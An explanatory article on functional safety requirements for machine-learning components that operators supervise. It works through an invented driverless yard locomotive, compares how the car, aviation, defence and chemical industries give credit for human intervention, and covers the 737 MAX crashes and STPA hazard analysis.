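# Functional safety requirements for machine-learning components that people supervise or work with

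## What a functional safety requirement is, and what machine learning and an operator change

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when it has to, such as a valve closing as pressure climbs or a train braking at a red signal. Other safety measures are passive, such as a fence or thick insulation. A functional safety requirement states what a system must do, and how dependably, to keep the risk from a hazard tolerable. Engineers have written such requirements for reactors, aircraft, railways and chemical plants for decades, and for most of that time the equipment followed rules that people had written. The behaviour of a machine learning (ML) component comes from data instead. Many ML components also work alongside an operator, the person who supervises or uses them and is supposed to catch their mistakes.

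An invented example, the yard locomotive, illustrates the terms. It has no driver on board and pulls wagons around a fenced rail yard at up to 10 km/h, by day and under floodlights at night. Its ML component is specified to work in these conditions, which are called its operating domain. The component uses images from cameras at the front to detect people on the track. When it detects someone, the locomotive brakes. A remote operator watches the same cameras over a video link and can also brake at any time.

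### From harm to integrity level

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its definitions reappear in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety-related equipment. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In the yard, an example of harm is the locomotive hitting and injuring a track worker.

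A hazard is a "potential source of harm". When writing requirements, it is more useful to define a hazard narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to harm in foreseeable conditions. For the yard locomotive, the hazard is that it keeps moving towards a person on the track. "A person on the track" would be a poor description of the hazard, because people cross yard tracks all day and the locomotive's designer cannot stop them. "The camera fails" would also be a poor description, because it is only one of many causes.

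Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For the locomotive, the analyst must estimate how often people are on the track ahead, how often the locomotive fails to stop for them, and how badly it injures them at 10 km/h. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and describes it as something for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to set. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service. Commercial jets carry so little risk that, at the 2022 rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

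A safety goal turns the hazard into an aim for the whole system. In this example, the goal is that the locomotive must not hit a person on the track. Nobody can build or test against this goal yet because it doesn't specify a distance, time or frequency.

The functional safety requirement supplies them. From 10 km/h, a train that slows by 0.2 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, and a delay of one second before the brakes bite adds 3 more. With a small margin, the requirement might read: when a person is on the track 25 metres or more ahead, the locomotive shall stop before reaching them, and shall fail to do so in at most one encounter in 5,000. (People who step out closer than 25 metres need a separate requirement, perhaps a lower speed near crossing points.)

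The one in 5,000 comes from the risk. Suppose that such an encounter happens once in 100 operating hours, that half of all failures to stop end in serious injury because the other half of the time the person jumps clear, and that the yard's owner and its regulator tolerate one serious injury in a million operating hours. With *p* as the probability that the locomotive fails to stop:

1/100 × *p* × 1/2 = 1/1,000,000, which gives *p* = 1/5,000.

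The figures are invented, but the calculation follows the usual order. It starts with the tolerable risk and ends with a requirement for the machine, without considering what the detector can actually achieve. The National Academies list eight steps for a functional safety assessment. The safety requirements come fourth, after hazard analysis, risk assessment and the choice of safeguards, and before design.

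An integrity level specifies how dependable a safety function must be and how rigorously its developers must work. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, the car industry has automotive levels (ASIL) from A to D, and aviation has development assurance levels (DAL), with A the most demanding. The National Academies give the examples of traffic lights, which might need SIL 1, and fly-by-wire flight controls, which might need SIL 4. A higher level generally means more redundancy, more testing and stricter limits on the design. For a safety function in frequent use, SIL 1 in IEC 61508 corresponds to between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter than the one below. The locomotive's target is two failed stops per million hours, which is within SIL 1. An assessor may accept a lower level for the machine if a person can be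 relied on to intervene. This is called credit for human action.

### Statements that resemble safety requirements

"The detector finds 99 per cent of the people in the test images" is a performance target that isn't tied to a hazard, and an average can hide the cases that matter. The National Academies point out that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. If the missing one per cent consists of workers crouching beside a coupling, the detector meets its target but the hazard remains. The figure is also measured per image, whereas the requirement is set per encounter, and a single encounter can contain a couple of hundred images. A performance target can become part of a safety requirement once somebody has derived it from the tolerable failure rate and specified the conditions under which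 it applies.

"The video display should be clear and easy to use" is a usability wish. It may be sensible, and a bad display may well contribute to an accident, but two testers could look at the same screen and disagree about whether it passes. The requirement "the display shall warn the operator within half a second if the picture freezes" gives them a definite test criterion. It also traces back to the hazard, because a frozen picture of an empty track looks exactly like a live one.

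"The operator must watch the video at all times" is a rule for a person. It changes nothing in the machine and protects the track worker only as far as people can follow it. A working procedure like this can still be part of functional safety, which IEC 61508 defines to include "other risk reduction measures" besides electronic equipment. But the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, then contains a claim about human behaviour, which needs evidence just as a claim about the brakes does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

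### What machine learning breaks

Conventional safety engineering assumes that somebody can write down in advance what the software must do. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation explains that engineers calculate a failure rate for hardware, which fails at random, but usually not for software. Instead, software developers follow a recognised process built around requirements, and the authority accepts that this process has made the remaining errors unlikely enough. The same assumption appears in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, which says that in safety arguments engineers have traditionally tried to prove that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions.

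No one can write such a specification for "a person on the track" when the input is an array of pixels. ISO/IEC list the lack of an "a priori specification" among the problems of verifying AI systems. According to the National Academies, data specify the correct behaviour of an ML component instead, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Developers depend on the component behaving smoothly between examples, which means that an input between two training examples should produce a response between the two corresponding labels. Some learning algorithms have difficulty achieving this.

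The developers of the yard locomotive might have fifty thousand labelled pictures of people in high-visibility vests, nearly all of them standing or walking. Nobody decided what happens when a worker in a dark rain cape kneels half behind a buffer. The outcome depends on the regularities the model learned in training, which can be the wrong ones. The National Academies mention a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

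Written specifications have gaps too, and safety engineers have always worked with uncertainty. EASA notes that component failure data are often imprecise, and that engineers following existing aviation guidance already allow for this conservatively. According to ISO/IEC, a learned model can be transparent and complete enough to check against safety requirements when a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. No such relationship is available for detecting people in video. An engineer can find a missing case by reading a written specification closely, but cannot check a set of images and several million trained parameters that way. EASA's response in 2024 was that it would initially accept components trained on labelled data only below the two highest assurance levels, and components trained on unlabelled data only at the low level D.

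Harm can also occur without a fault. Suppose low sun shines into the yard locomotive's camera, and the detector reports an empty track while a worker stands in the glare. The lens is clean, the processor works, and the software computes exactly the function that training produced. Retraining may correct this particular error, but distance, poor light, rain and fog also make the visual signal ambiguous. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with ML "will never be perfect", so the surrounding system has to be designed to account for their errors.

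It is debatable whether such a miss counts as a failure in the older sense. IEC 61508 recognises systematic failures, which follow deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. A network that no longer learns will normally give the same output for the same image, so the miss arguably qualifies, with the gap in the training data as its cause. Classifying it this way helps little in practice, because engineers look for systematic failures by comparing a design with its specification, and no specification covers the glare. The usual defences against random faults do not help either, because two working processors running the same network will both report that the track is empty.

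### Two kinds of safety and the standards for them

Engineers therefore split the work between two disciplines. Functional safety in the strict sense deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a stuck brake valve or frozen video. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with harm from a system that works as designed but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or that people misuse in a foreseeable way. SOTIF covers both the glare and the operator who takes a lack of alerts from the detector as an all-clear and turns to another screen.

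An analyst has to examine both what happens if each part fails and the limits of a healthy detector, because the first analysis will miss the glare and the second will miss the stuck valve. Either one puts the track worker in the same danger, so the allowance of one failed stop in 5,000 encounters has to cover both. If misses by a healthy detector use up the whole allowance, none is left for faults.

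The standards follow the same division. IEC 61508 is the general standard for malfunction in electrical and programmable equipment, and individual industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62425 for railway signalling. ISO 21448 (2022), also for road vehicles, covers the intended functionality. Two newer documents deal with AI directly. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses to publish material ahead of a full standard. The ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI (TR 5469) applies across industries but is only a technical report, which describes risk factors and methods and sets no requirements.

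ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor that will set such requirements, is unfinished. ISO's catalogue still listed Part 1 as a committee draft under development in June 2026. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will contain examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to the German project entry for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, that part covers requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled systems, and for AI as a tool in developing and verifying safety functions. Developers are to use it with the existing functional safety standards, so IEC 61508 stays in force.

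Carmakers may get numerical targets from a new international standard on automotive AI safety. Chinese and US experts will jointly lead its development because current standards offer only general principles, the Chinese broadcaster CRI reported in September 2026 in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cited a ceiling of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which developers would then have to divide among AI subsystems and driving scenarios. This would derive each target from a limit for the whole system, a step that a bare performance target lacks. The ceiling looks generous, at ten times the highest rate of dangerous failure that IEC 61508 allows at SIL 1, although the comparison is loose because Li did not define an incident.

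### What the operator changes

Adding a person who can brake may not be enough to solve both problems. According to the National Academies, the usual models of the development process capture the human role poorly. A human controller can prevent harm, but can also lose situational awareness (perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next), miss the signs of a threat and take the wrong action. One line of research therefore treats the operator and machine as a team and tries to ensure that the team as a whole reaches the target risk. In this kind of human-machine teaming, the two share a task and depend on each other's work. EASA warn that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

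The division of labour between person and machine affects how much depends on the person. EASA's 2024 concept paper grades this division, building on a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The model separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. EASA adds authority, meaning the ability of the person or machine to make decisions without the other's approval.

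| Level | What the machine does | Authority of the person | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Interpret it, decide and act |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision, for instance by suggesting options | Full | Choose, knowing that the list may be partial, and act |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions, and some decisions, under direction | Full | Monitor actively, with the means to check every decision and intervene in every action |
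| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions in relative independence | Partial | Monitor actively, share an understanding of the situation, take on tasks as the division of work shifts, remain able to intervene in every action |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions | Limited, upon alerting | Respond to alerts and override where safety or security demands it |
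| 3B, non-supervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions | None | Nothing during operation |

In EASA's examples, a system that proposes a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is at Level 1B. An automatic landing that the pilot can break off is at 2A, and a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and renegotiates who does what is at 2B. An operator who watches over a fleet of drones and ends one flight when an alert comes is working at 3A. Up to Level 2, the person remains accountable for the operation; EASA left accountability at Level 3 to later guidance. EASA classifies each system at the highest level it reaches, and uses that level and the separate integrity level to decide how much evidence an applicant must produce.

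EASA is still revising the scheme. In June 2026 it released a proposed new issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. EASA's current overview also has a Level 0 for systems that process information with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision.

EASA wrote the levels for aviation, but they can also be applied to the yard. The locomotive brakes before the operator could check the decision, and the operator can step in at any time, so it is Level 2. It cannot renegotiate tasks as a virtual co-pilot would, but EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which makes it 2B. The classification depends on the operator's ability to intervene in every decision. An operator notices a needless stop at once, but if the detector misses someone,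 the locomotive dangerously carries on and the operator gets no signal. To use the authority that Level 2 assigns, the operator has to keep watching the track unprompted. If the yard's owner gives the same operator six locomotives and an alarm that sounds when one of them needs attention, the arrangement becomes Level 3A. The operator then no longer protects anyone the detector misses, unless something other than the detector can set off the alarm.

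## When a safety case counts on a person to act

An analyst takes credit for human action when they claim a lower risk, or set a looser requirement for the machine, because they expect a person to intervene. In the rail yard, the locomotive is allowed to fail to stop in at most one encounter in 5,000. If the analyst can show that the remote operator brakes in time for nine out of ten of the people the detector misses, the detector can miss one person in 500 and the yard still meets its target (leaving brake faults aside). The developer then needs far less data, because one miss in 500 is easier to demonstrate than one in 5,000. But when the detector misses a track worker, the worker's only remaining protection is the operator, who may brake in time less often than the analyst claimed.

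### How four industries grant the credit

In the car industry's ISO 26262, the credit is given through controllability, which is how likely the driver or someone else on the road is to avoid harm once the hazard has arisen. The analyst rates each hazard for the severity of the injuries (S0 to S3), exposure to the situations in which it matters (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* describes the allocation table that turns these ratings into an integrity level. The table below lists the controllability classes, as named in Automotive IQ's *Car safety*, and the integrity level each gives a hazard with the highest severity and exposure.

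| Class | Name | Drivers or others usually able to avoid harm | Result for a severe, frequent hazard (S3, E4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage | No ASIL |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99 per cent or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90 per cent or more, but under 99 | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90 per cent | ASIL D |

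A lane-keeping function that can wrongly steer a car towards oncoming traffic needs ASIL D if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could hold the car in its lane. If the designers limit the steering motor to a force that practically any driver can overpower, the analyst can argue for a controllability class of C1, and the requirement falls two grades to ASIL B. The target for random hardware failures then loosens from 10 to 100 per billion hours, and the developers may use less rigorous methods.

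The percentages look more exact than they are. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that engineers have to make many assumptions to reach a rating, even with the examples in the standard. Showing by experiment that 99 per cent of drivers would cope takes a large sample. The figure is also a share of unprepared drivers, which differs from the share of occasions on which one trained operator would cope.

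Aviation engineers give credit for the crew's actions when they classify a malfunction by its effects. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a "major" failure condition, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" condition, which can leave the crew too overloaded to do their tasks accurately, and about once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" one, which kills more than one person. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

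The FAA counts the crew's ability to recognise a malfunction and respond as an "alleviating factor" that can lower the malfunction's severity classification. Suppose a malfunction would crash the aircraft if nobody reacted, but would only add to the workload if the pilots reacted promptly. Rating it major instead of catastrophic allows it to happen 10,000 times as often and removes the requirement that no single failure can cause it. The aircraft would then be as safe as under the catastrophic rating only if crews failed to respond properly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. The FAA doesn't ask applicants to show this, because it considers the probability of crew error infeasible to quantify. If the crew can recognise the signs and the response doesn't overload them, the applicant may treat the response as "satisfactorily accomplished".

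The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), grades software by how much control it has and how much opportunity others have to step in. The analyst uses this grade, called a control category, in place of a failure probability and combines it with the severity of the possible accident to find a criticality index.

| Control category | What the software does | Index if an accident could kill | Index if it could disable someone permanently but partially |
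|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of a planned and safe intervention | 1 | 1 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
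| 4, influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no accident depends on the operator acting | 3 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls safety-related hardware nor provides safety-related information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, at index 3 they may skip the design analysis as well, and at index 4 they need only run safety tests. For software that could kill someone, a chance to intervene does not reduce the required analysis and testing, because categories 1 and 2 carry the same index. The yard locomotive's detector would therefore be at index 1 with or without its remote operator. To reach category 3, the locomotive would need several independent safeguards, and an operator who watches the detector's own cameras is hardly independent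 of it.

The same standard ranks ways to reduce risk by effectiveness. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by altering the design, adding engineered safety features and providing warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone when an accident could kill or disable someone. They cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings.

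Revision E is still in force. The latest edition in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* dates from September 2023, and *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a Department of the Air Force instruction dated 1 May 2026, still refers to revision E. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association. The slides also describe a plan to publish a revision F in increments if the responsible bodies agree.

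Engineers at chemical plants and refineries often use layer of protection analysis, in which they list the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident and give each one a probability of failing when needed. They conventionally assume a one-in-ten chance that an operator's response to an alarm will fail. This figure applies only if the alarm works independently of the equipment that caused the problem, a written procedure specifies the response, the operator has practised it, and there is enough time, often ten minutes or more.

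A refinery operator with an alarm, a rehearsed procedure and ten minutes to act reduces the assessed frequency of an accident tenfold. An airline crew with a few seconds to act can justify allowing a malfunction to occur 10,000 times as often. Some of the difference is because pilots train intensively and work in pairs. But much of it is because the FAA assigns no probability to crew error, so an assessment must either assume the crew will respond correctly every time or call for a redesign.

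### The argument and where it can fail

All these credits depend on the same four premises about a failure of the machine:

1. The person notices it in time.
2. The person diagnoses it correctly.
3. The person is able to act.
4. The person does all this as reliably with the automation present as without it.

A missed detection in the yard is hard for the operator to notice because it looks like normal operation, and there is little time to respond. At 10 km/h the locomotive covers 2.8 metres a second, and it needs 22 of the 25 metres in the requirement to stop. An operator who waits until the 25-metre point to see whether the detector will brake has about one second, less any video delay, to realise that it won't and press the button. The operator could brake earlier, as soon as a distant figure appears, but would then be doing the detector's job and stopping the train for everyone who was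 about to step clear. For situations that need immediate action, the FAA wants a warning while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the catastrophe, but the yard's operator gets no warning.

A person who notices that something is wrong may not know what it is. In closely connected systems, a single failure can set off several alerts, because each system that receives the bad signal registers a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly work out from the successive failure messages that the airspeed probes were blocked, or which procedure to use. The operator has the opposite problem when an ML component gives no alert. If the yard locomotive keeps rolling towards a worker near the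 rails, the operator can't tell whether the detector has missed the worker or correctly registered that the worker is clear of the track.

A person who diagnoses a failure correctly still cannot respond if the failure has also removed the means to act. The remote operator's picture and brake command may well travel over the same radio link, in which case one fault disables both. The designers can make the locomotive brake automatically whenever the link drops, but the safety case should then credit that protection to the machine, not the operator.

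The last premise, that people are equally reliable with and without automation, is the easiest to overlook. Figures for human performance often come from people doing the task themselves. Perhaps 99 out of 100 drivers with their hands on the wheel can correct a sudden swerve. After an hour of automated steering, the same drivers are supervising a machine, and people check a machine less when it usually works. They also get less practice at taking over. A more dependable detector may therefore leave the operator less able to catch its remaining errors, so a developer cannot simply reuse a figure measured before the automation was introduced.

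The main reply to these objections is that people do rescue failing machines. Accident reports understate how often this happens because they cover the cases in which the rescue failed. A pilot who switches off a faulty system and lands normally seldom prompts an investigation. The FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, already allowed applicants to take "full credit" for reasonable crew tasks, and commercial flying has reached its very low level of risk under that practice. The FAA still uses probability thresholds derived from work on Concorde in the 1960s because it considers the safety achieved in service to be still acceptable. An analyst who assumed that people never help would overstate the risk, and might see no reason to give them controls they could have used.

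This is a good argument for giving people some credit, but it gives little indication of how much to give them for a new function, because the record covers malfunctions that crews had trained for and could recognise. The analyst has to make the case for each failure separately, including the signs it produces and the time it leaves for a person to respond.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, tested the premises about noticing and diagnosis. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a control function that followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail,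 to push the nose down. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

Boeing considered that MCAS might act when it should not. According to the NTSB, the company classified this hazard as major in the normal range of flight, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. In making this classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the extra force on the control column, and would follow memorised procedures. If the nose-down movement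 continued, Boeing assumed they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with its own checklist. Under that checklist, pilots set two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor from both the pilots' switches and the automatic commands, and then trim by hand.

Boeing used such assumptions for the flight controls on all its models, and they agreed with the FAA's regulations and guidance. One FAA document on flight testing contained the assumption that the pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce such forces. If the assumptions were wrong, the FAA had made the same mistake as Boeing, and the NTSB was concerned that other manufacturers might have made it too.

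Pilots also evaluated the hazard in an engineering flight simulator, where Boeing's engineers made the stabiliser move at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, because the tests concerned how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. On a real flight, a false angle-of-attack reading could also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard in a simulator again, and its classification stayed the same.

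The faulty reading first occurred on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia whose crew landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, then returned them to normal, and the problem came back almost at once. He turned the motor off again, and the crew completed three checklists and flew on with manual trim. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

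The same aircraft took off with a different crew on 29 October 2018, and the sensors disagreed by the same amount. The pilots asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They countered the first nose-down movements, then kept the flaps extended for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement with the electric trim, but only partly reversed the last few. The NTSB's account contains no sign that they used the cutout switches. All 189 people on board died.

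On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they set them. This was the right remedy, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches had disconnected the electric trim that could have relieved the load. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which implies that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

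Boeing's assumption that crews would notice the movement held up in part, since all three crews felt or saw its effect and trimmed against it. The assumption that they would diagnose it held up much less well. None of the crews started the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first movement, while the column was rattling and other alerts pointed to other checklists. Boeing had also expected crews to recognise a runaway from continuous movement, but the movement came in bursts, with a pause each time a pilot trimmed. On the Ethiopian flight, the assumption that the crew could act also failed, since the pilots identified the remedy but could not regain control.

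The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It worked from preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training and earlier experience also influence those responses. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would cope, but one success in three is hard to reconcile with a classification that is justified only if crews almost never fail. Boeing could have identified the alerts missing from its analysis by checking its own designs, because engineers had written down how each system used the sensor. The developer of a learned detector has no comparable list of the ways it can fail.

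### Reforms since the accidents

The first response was a new procedure. On 7 November 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA ordered a revision of the 737 MAX flight manual. The revision described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks this kind of measure last. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. Boeing then redesigned the function. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, so safety depends much less on how quickly a crew identifies the problem.

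In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that, wherever a manufacturer had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, the safety assessment considered the effect of every possible alert on their response. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions, make those methods part of certification, and require systems that show crews which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no one could evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design.

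The largest change to the US regulations on safety assessment since then is the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024. It was mostly a response to older concerns. A working group had recommended common criteria for all aircraft systems in 2010, and EASA had adopted them in 2020. The rule also addresses four NTSB recommendations made between 1999 and 2014. Much of the rule deals with latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur and which can combine with a later failure to cause an accident. The important provision for crews is that the aircraft must give them information about unsafe conditions so that they can correct those conditions "in a timely manner". The FAA added this phrase at the request of Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities.

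Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that accompanies the rule, an applicant who relies on a crew's response should verify that the system actually provides the signs the crew is meant to respond to, that the crew will recognise them, and that the crew has a reasonable chance of completing the action in time. The applicant should also consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all, and should not substitute crew action for sound system design. The 1988 version already required that warnings be clear and that the response not take exceptional skill or strength, but it did not include these checks.

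The new guidance still falls short of what the NTSB wanted. The FAA tells applicants to consider alerts and the complexity of the situation, but only says that specialists' judgement "may need to be confirmed" by simulator or flight tests in complex cases. An applicant could follow this advice and still leave out an alert that changes what pilots do. The FAA also still considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew error, so the crew receives either full credit or none.

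Manufacturers have begun to work on the missing methods. In December 2024 the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) submitted its report *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* to the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators. The standards organisation ASTM has a guide for highly autonomous aircraft, last updated in July 2026, with methods for explaining what the automation and the pilot each do in normal operation and after a failure. Such an explanation could expose a hidden assumption that a pilot will step in, but it doesn't show that a pilot can perform the role it describes.

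The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also sets out principles for aircraft that rely more heavily on automation. It lists highly complex systems and changes to pilots' tasks and qualifications as sources of new risk. The agency completed the document internally in September 2025 and released it later, as Broderick reported in *FAA Releases Aircraft Automation ‘Framework’ Principles*. Kathy Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on flight-deck human factors, said in remarks reported by The Air Current that the framework covers every type of automation, whether or not it uses AI. It therefore covers a rule-based function like MCAS. EASA's roadmap for AI anticipates fully autonomous airliners some time after 2050, but the FAA makes no assumption about how far or how fast automation will advance. Its framework applies current regulatory policy to new designs, so a manufacturer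 that wants credit for a pilot's response still has to justify it under the 2024 rule.

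## Finding the hazards that arise between operator and machine

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by considering how a system's parts can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they take the parts one at a time and trace the consequences of each fault. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. For the yard locomotive, they would find a dead camera, a stuck brake valve, a lost radio link and perhaps an operator who has fallen asleep with either method.

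Both methods could easily miss an accident in which every part works as specified and the operator follows instructions. Suppose the operator's display shows a green "track clear" banner whenever the detector finds nobody, and the operator's instructions are to brake when a person appears on the display. One morning, low sun hides a kneeling worker from the camera. The detector misses the worker, but its overall miss rate is still within the permitted limit. The banner stays green, as designed. Nobody appears on the display, so the operator does not brake, and the locomotive hits the worker.

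### Accidents without a failed part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains why the older methods miss such accidents. Engineers can analyse parts separately and combine the results only if the parts act independently, behave the same way alone as together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. Many electromechanical systems come close enough to meeting these conditions, but an operator and a machine that constantly react to each other do not.

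One of the handbook's examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit a highway embankment.

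In a less serious case, the rudder pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left this movement out. Pilots did not feel the dip, so they braked longer and harder than they needed to. Adding the missing feedback was a better solution than fitting stronger pedals, which an engineer who looked only at the pedals would have done.

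### From losses to constraints

Leveson and Thomas teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for situations in which giving a command, or failing to give one, would be dangerous, and then ask why a person or a machine might do either.

The analysis starts with the losses that the people involved want to prevent. For the yard, the main one is injury to a person. The analyst then lists the hazards. The yard's first hazard, H-1, is that the locomotive keeps moving towards a person on the track. Reversing this gives a constraint on the whole system, that the locomotive must not keep moving towards a person on the track.

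The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. In the yard, a manager gives the operator orders and procedures, the operator sends commands to the locomotive, and the locomotive's controller works the brakes. The video and the banner go back to the operator. Each controller, human or automatic, also has a process model, which is its internal representation of the thing it controls. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw. Here it shows that everything the operator knows about the track comes from the cameras that the detector also uses.

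The diagram also shows that two controllers can work the same brake. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes the "tug-of-war" that can follow when a person and a machine make competing plans. Its example is the two 737 MAX crashes, where nothing in the design detected that MCAS and the pilots were working against each other. In the yard, the operator might release a brake that the detector has just applied.

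The analyst then examines each command for situations in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the operator's brake command.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the yard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator does not brake when a person is on the track ahead and the locomotive is not braking | H-1 |
| Somebody gives it | The operator brakes hard while a worker is riding on the step of a wagon | None listed yet |
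| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator brakes when the person is less than 22 metres ahead | H-1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator releases the brake before the person has left the track | H-1 |

No hazard on the list covers the worker on the step, so the analyst would add a second hazard, that the locomotive jolts somebody riding on it.

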